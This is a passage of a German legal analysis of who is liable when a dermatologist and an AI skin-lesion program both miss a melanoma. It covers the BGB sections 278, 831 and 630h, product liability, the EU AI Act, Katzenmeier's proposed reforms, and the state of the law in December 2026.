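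The hardest case is when the physician and the program are both wrong, for example when the program classifies a mole as harmless, the dermatologist agrees, and it is a melanoma. If the photograph was sharp, the patient reported nothing unusual and a careful examination showed nothing suspicious, there was no treatment error. But agreeing with the program is no defence in itself because, as the commission observes, physician and software can both be mistaken. If the dermatologist never looked at the mole, the program's opinion was the only one, and failing to examine the mole was an error. That error may not have caused the harm, since a proper examination might also have found nothing.

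### Final responsibility and the AI Act

In May 2025 the Deutscher Ärztetag (2025), the German Medical Assembly, resolved that final responsibility for diagnosis, for deciding whether treatment is indicated and for the treatment itself must remain with the physician and not pass to an AI system. Ritter reports that the assembly also insisted on distinguishing between assisting a decision and automating it. The 2026 motion by Rubenbauer and colleagues would also give patients the right to a second opinion from a physician who does not use AI.

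The 2025 resolution concerns who decides. It does not bind the courts or make physicians liable for every software error. The ethics commission had already warned that insisting on physicians' responsibility must not leave the whole burden on the individual physician, because hospitals choose the systems and manufacturers build them.

The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly. Article 26 addresses the "deployer" of a high-risk system, and high-risk systems include AI software that requires a conformity assessment under the EU's medical device rules. Ritter explains that a hospital is the deployer if it buys an image-analysis program for its physicians, while a physician who enters an image and uses the result is only a user. The Bundesärztekammer notes that physicians who run their own practice can also be deployers.

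A deployer must ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions and must assign suitable people to oversee it. It must also report serious incidents, keep the system's automatic logs and tell staff that the system is in use. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse a result. The Act leaves open when a physician should do so, and the specialist standard still determines this.

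These duties do not apply yet. The Bundesärztekammer's 2025 text gives August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates, but the EU has since postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the later of which applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. However, the equipment duties Katzenmeier describes already require hospitals to train their staff and monitor their systems.

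## Judging liability after an AI error

Suppose the dermatologist and the program both missed the patient's melanoma, which had spread by the time another physician found it. The patient sues for damages. The dermatologist works for a hospital, which bought the program. The court's medical expert concludes that the dermatologist examined the mole as a competent specialist would, that the hospital trained its staff and installed every update, and that nobody there could have recognised the program's mistake. Under the law as Katzenmeier described it in 2024, the patient will probably receive no damages.

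### Claims against the hospital

On these facts, neither the dermatologist nor the hospital breached a duty of their own, so the most obvious claim fails in contract and in tort.

Section 630h(1) BGB could help the patient, because it presumes an error if the harm came from a general treatment risk that the treating party could fully control. The usual examples are faulty equipment and poor hygiene. Katzenmeier rejects the presumption for autonomous systems. He thinks the hospital would have to fully control what the system does in the particular situation, not just whether it is used, and the system's autonomy rules that out. He would apply the presumption only where the hospital could have avoided the failure. Oliver Brand, who wrote about liability and insurance for medical robots in 2019, disagrees and would apply it.

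Katzenmeier's reading fits the words "fully controllable" better, since even a well-serviced program can misread the next image. The dispute would not decide this patient's case, because the hospital can prove that it did everything required and so rebut the presumption. Brand's view would help patients more where the hospital's records are missing or incomplete.

The next possibility is to treat the program's mistake as the hospital's own. Under section 278 BGB, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, so the hospital would have to pay if the dermatologist had been careless. Gunther Teubner and Jan-Erik Schirmer want to apply the section by analogy to autonomous systems, and Philipp Hacker agrees for fully autonomous ones. They argue that a hospital should not escape liability by giving a machine work it would otherwise have given to a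 person.

Katzenmeier has two objections to applying section 278 to AI by analogy. The section requires someone whose breach of duty the court can attribute to the hospital, and an AI system cannot have duties because it has no legal capacity. Even if it could, nobody could accuse it of fault, because negligence, in his view, has a subjective component. Buchner (2022), in *Artificial intelligence as a challenge for the law*, also rejects the analogy, but because it would make physicians responsible for product safety, which is the job of the manufacturer and the notified body, the organisation that certifies the device. He argues that physicians must be able to rely on the certificate, since they cannot examine a complex algorithm themselves.

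One reply to Katzenmeier's objection about fault is that a court could ask whether a careful person in the program's place would have made the same mistake, much as it already does for a tired physician. But treating the program like a human assistant would not help the patient if a careful human reader would also have missed this melanoma, because the hospital would not be liable for the assistant's mistake either.

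### The machine as assistant

Under Section 831 BGB, a tort provision, anyone who appoints a helper to carry out a task must pay for harm the helper unlawfully causes in doing it, even if the helper is not at fault. The law presumes that the employer was careless in choosing or supervising the helper, so the liability is for the employer's own fault.

Katzenmeier therefore accepts an analogy under section 831 that he rejects under section 278. He draws on philosophers of information who think present systems cannot bear responsibility in the full sense but can be accountable. In legal terms, he says, such a system cannot be at fault but can act unlawfully. Its lack of legal capacity matters less under section 831, which is modelled partly on the Roman householder's liability for a slave, who also lacked legal capacity. The Deutscher Juristentag also adopted the analogy in 2022. Brand and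 Renate Schaub dispute that a machine can act unlawfully.

Some authors compare AI with animals, because section 833 BGB makes the keeper of a pet liable regardless of fault. Katzenmeier replies that German courts may not extend strict liability by analogy, since only the legislature can create it. The section merely presumes fault for working animals, so an analogy to that rule would be possible. He still finds it unconvincing, because animals act on instinct, while an autonomous system chooses between options within certain limits and so is more like a human assistant.

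This analogy may apply to the mole program, even though Katzenmeier developed it for autonomous systems and the program only gave advice. A laboratory assistant who reports a wrong value also harms the patient only through the physician who acts on it, yet section 831 can still apply to the assistant's employer.

Exculpation usually defeats the claim. The hospital is not liable if it proves that it chose and supervised the assistant carefully, or that the harm would have occurred anyway. Katzenmeier expects this defence to succeed regularly for users of autonomous systems, because they cannot influence the particular decision and need only show that they did their duty. The analogy still has some value, since a hospital may lose if it cannot explain why it chose a program or how it monitored it. The hospital in this case wins because it has evidence of both.

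### The claim against the manufacturer

The patient can also sue the company that made the program. Germany's Product Liability Act makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under the old version, which Katzenmeier describes, lawyers disagreed about whether software supplied online was a product, and he thought it was.

The patient then has to prove a defect, meaning that the program was less safe than people were entitled to expect. One wrong result does not prove this, because a program that finds 90% of melanomas misses one in ten even when it works as promised. Katzenmeier suggests comparing an AI system with similar AI systems instead of with a careful human, so it would help the patient if comparable programs had recognised this melanoma. The patient must also prove that the defect caused the harm. Both points are hard to prove because AI systems are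 opaque and networked, especially since the manufacturer holds most of the information.

Under the old Act, the manufacturer is not liable even for a proven defect if the product was free of defects when it came onto the market, or if nobody could have detected the defect at that time. Many lawyers think the second exception covers an autonomous system's unforeseeable behaviour. Teubner objects that programmers deliberately made the behaviour unpredictable, so it is hardly an unknown risk.

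Under general tort law, the manufacturer also has duties after the sale. It must watch for unknown dangers, including those that arise when its product is combined with other companies' products, and if necessary warn users or recall the product. For AI, Katzenmeier says, this includes checking how the system learns and, where data protection law allows, the data it learns from. Here the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault, which it can do if the mistake was unforeseeable and unavoidable.

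Buchner adds the notified body as a possible defendant. He cites a 2020 judgment on defective breast implants, in which the BGH held that notified bodies must also protect the patients who receive a device. To rely on it, the patient would have to show that the body neglected its duties when assessing the program.

### The dispute over the "liability gap"

Many experts call this result a liability gap. Katzenmeier considers the term misleading because it suggests that every loss must give rise to a claim. He relies on the rule *casum sentit dominus*, which he defended again in his 2026 statement to the Bundestag. Under this rule, the person who suffers a loss bears it unless there is a reason to make someone else pay. The reason can be that the other person caused the harm unlawfully and through their own fault, or that they are responsible for a special danger.

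Teubner calls the rule merciless and is among the critics who consider it unjust to treat new digital risks as ordinary risks of life that patients have to bear. He argues that a person who uses an algorithm for their own benefit should be liable when it acts unlawfully, even if using it was lawful. This offers the kind of reason Katzenmeier demands, so the two disagree about whether benefiting from a machine's work is a good enough reason for liability.

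Katzenmeier is right that an uncompensated loss does not in itself show that the law is deficient. A patient can be harmed by a mistake that no careful human physician would have avoided, and German law leaves that loss uncompensated too. But his argument is weaker when the product was defective and the patient loses the lawsuit only because the evidence is inaccessible. The law already recognises a reason to make the manufacturer pay in that case. Katzenmeier's own proposals largely address this problem.

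### Katzenmeier's reforms

Katzenmeier wants manufacturers to remain liable without fault, but only for defective products. He thinks they should have to prove that their digital products were not defective. Only the EU could make this change for the Product Liability Act, because the underlying EU directive puts the burden of proof on the injured person. In general tort law, German courts could make the change themselves, and he wants them to if the legislature does nothing. He also wants courts to make causation easier to prove, since patients have no influence on how AI systems are networked and should not bear the risk that nobody can reconstruct what happened. Because manufacturers can change their software through updates, he thinks their liability should no longer depend only on the software's condition when it first came onto the market.

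For users, Katzenmeier proposes abolishing exculpation under section 831, a simpler change but one with larger consequences for hospitals. He considers exculpation misguided even for human assistants. An injured person can at least sue a human assistant as well as the employer, but a machine has no money and cannot be sued.

Without exculpation, a hospital could have to pay if the machine acted unlawfully, even if the hospital and its physicians met the standard of care. Careful selection, training and monitoring would no longer be a defence. The same would apply to a dermatologist who bought the program for their own practice, but probably not to one employed by the hospital, because section 831 applies to whoever appoints the assistant, in this case the hospital. Katzenmeier does not draw this distinction and usually calls both the physician and the hospital the "user".

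Katzenmeier's proposal to abolish exculpation is hard to reconcile with the spirit of his reply to Zech, in which he defended the fault principle. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the reply concerns current law, which the proposal would change. His proposal also requires the machine to have acted unlawfully, whereas Zech treats its autonomy as a ground of liability. Even so, a careful hospital would pay in many of the same cases under either approach.

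How many AI errors a hospital would be liable for depends on when a machine acts unlawfully, which Katzenmeier does not define in detail. German courts generally do not hold an employer liable for a human assistant who did what any carefully chosen and supervised person would have done. If they applied this rule to AI, the hospital would not be liable for missing a melanoma that any good program would have missed. If instead causing an injury were enough to make the machine's act unlawful, the hospital would be liable for nearly every harmful mistake, and the reform would come close to strict liability.

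### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability makes someone pay because they are responsible for a special danger, even if they acted lawfully and carefully. Gerhard Wagner and Zech favour it for AI, as did the Deutscher Juristentag in 2022. Its main advantage is that the patient would not have to prove a defect, only that the digital system's specific risk caused the injury.

Katzenmeier objects that only the EU could introduce strict liability for manufacturers, and that liability for lawful conduct may discourage innovation. He also borrows an argument from Teubner, who distinguishes the danger of a computer malfunctioning from that of an autonomous system making a wrong decision. Strict liability was designed for dangerous things, so it does not fit the second danger well. The innovation argument is awkward for Katzenmeier because abolishing exculpation would also make hospitals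 liable for lawful conduct.

Strict liability could fall on the user rather than the manufacturer, as it does for road accidents. The keeper of a car pays the victim through an insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Katzenmeier sees the advantage for patients but notes that this second step adds costs. He leaves open how to divide liability between manufacturer and user, and says only that the law must weigh who controls the risk, who benefits and to whom it can attribute the harm.

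Buchner rejects the comparison between AI and cars that the European Parliament used in 2020 when it proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. He argues that a physician who uses a certified program for its intended purpose is fulfilling a duty to treat the patient, not choosing to create a danger. This argument is persuasive for an individual physician but less so for a hospital that buys a program mainly to save money.

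Germany could replace individual liability with collective insurance, as it has done for accidents at work, or add a compensation fund to the existing rules. The patient would then have a claim without proving which person or company caused the injury. Katzenmeier accepts that this would make compensation much simpler, but he objects that it is difficult to define which injuries to cover, that people may take less care if a common fund pays, and that nobody has settled how to finance such a scheme. The first problem would arise here, because someone would still have to decide whether the patient suffered from an AI error or from a cancer that was hard to recognise.

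### The law in December 2026

The EU has since replaced its product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which came into force in December 2024 and which Germany must apply from 9 December 2026. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gave 8 October 2026 as the date of the Bundestag's vote on the implementing Act. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, confirms that the Bundestag passed the Act that week. According to Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, the Act applies from 9 December and expressly covers AI systems.

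PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) explains that the government's bill covers only products placed on the market from that date. If the hospital's mole program came onto the market in 2025, the old rules would normally still apply to it.

The medical lawyer van Hövell (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, describes the bill's rules on proof. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose internal documents. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke binding safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. Where a product is so complex that the patient cannot prove the defect or the causal link precisely, the patient need only show that they are likely. Nicolas confirms that the Act as passed contains disclosure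 duties and rules that make proof easier.

| Katzenmeier's demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer liable without fault, but only for defects | Met |
| Liability takes account of updates after the sale | Largely met |
| Manufacturer must disprove the defect | Partly met |
| Easier proof of causation against manufacturers | Largely met |
| No exculpation under section 831 | Not met |

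The patient must first establish the facts that trigger a presumption of defect, so the burden of proof is only partly reversed. A missed melanoma would hardly count as an obvious malfunction if the manufacturer had stated that the program misses one in ten. The patient would probably have to rely on the rule for complex products and show that a defect was likely, for instance with evidence that the program performed worse than promised on similar skin.

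The bill also keeps the defence that nobody could have detected the defect given the state of science and technology. This is harder to prove than that the hospital could not have noticed it, since the manufacturer knows the training data and can test the program on thousands of images. Van Hövell adds that a manufacturer who keeps control of a product cannot escape liability merely because the defect arose later, if it came from software, an update or a missing security update.

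Little has changed for claims against hospitals and physicians. In June 2026, van Hövell still listed exculpation under section 831 as available. The EU has also abandoned its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which would have eased proof in fault-based claims. The directive would not have created a new ground of liability, as Katzenmeier noted, so it would not have helped a patient whose hospital had done everything right.

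In June 2026 van Hövell knew of no German judgment on the liability of physicians or hospitals for using AI. The closest decisions came from other fields. In 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel held a company responsible for false information that its automated system had published, and in November 2025 Berlin's highest regional court, the Kammergericht, required lawyers to check every AI-generated citation. A court hearing a medical case could cite these decisions against a physician who accepted a result without checking it. They offer little guidance on cases like the dermatologist's, where the physician examined the mole, saw nothing wrong, and could not have found the mistake by checking, as a lawyer can by looking up a citation.
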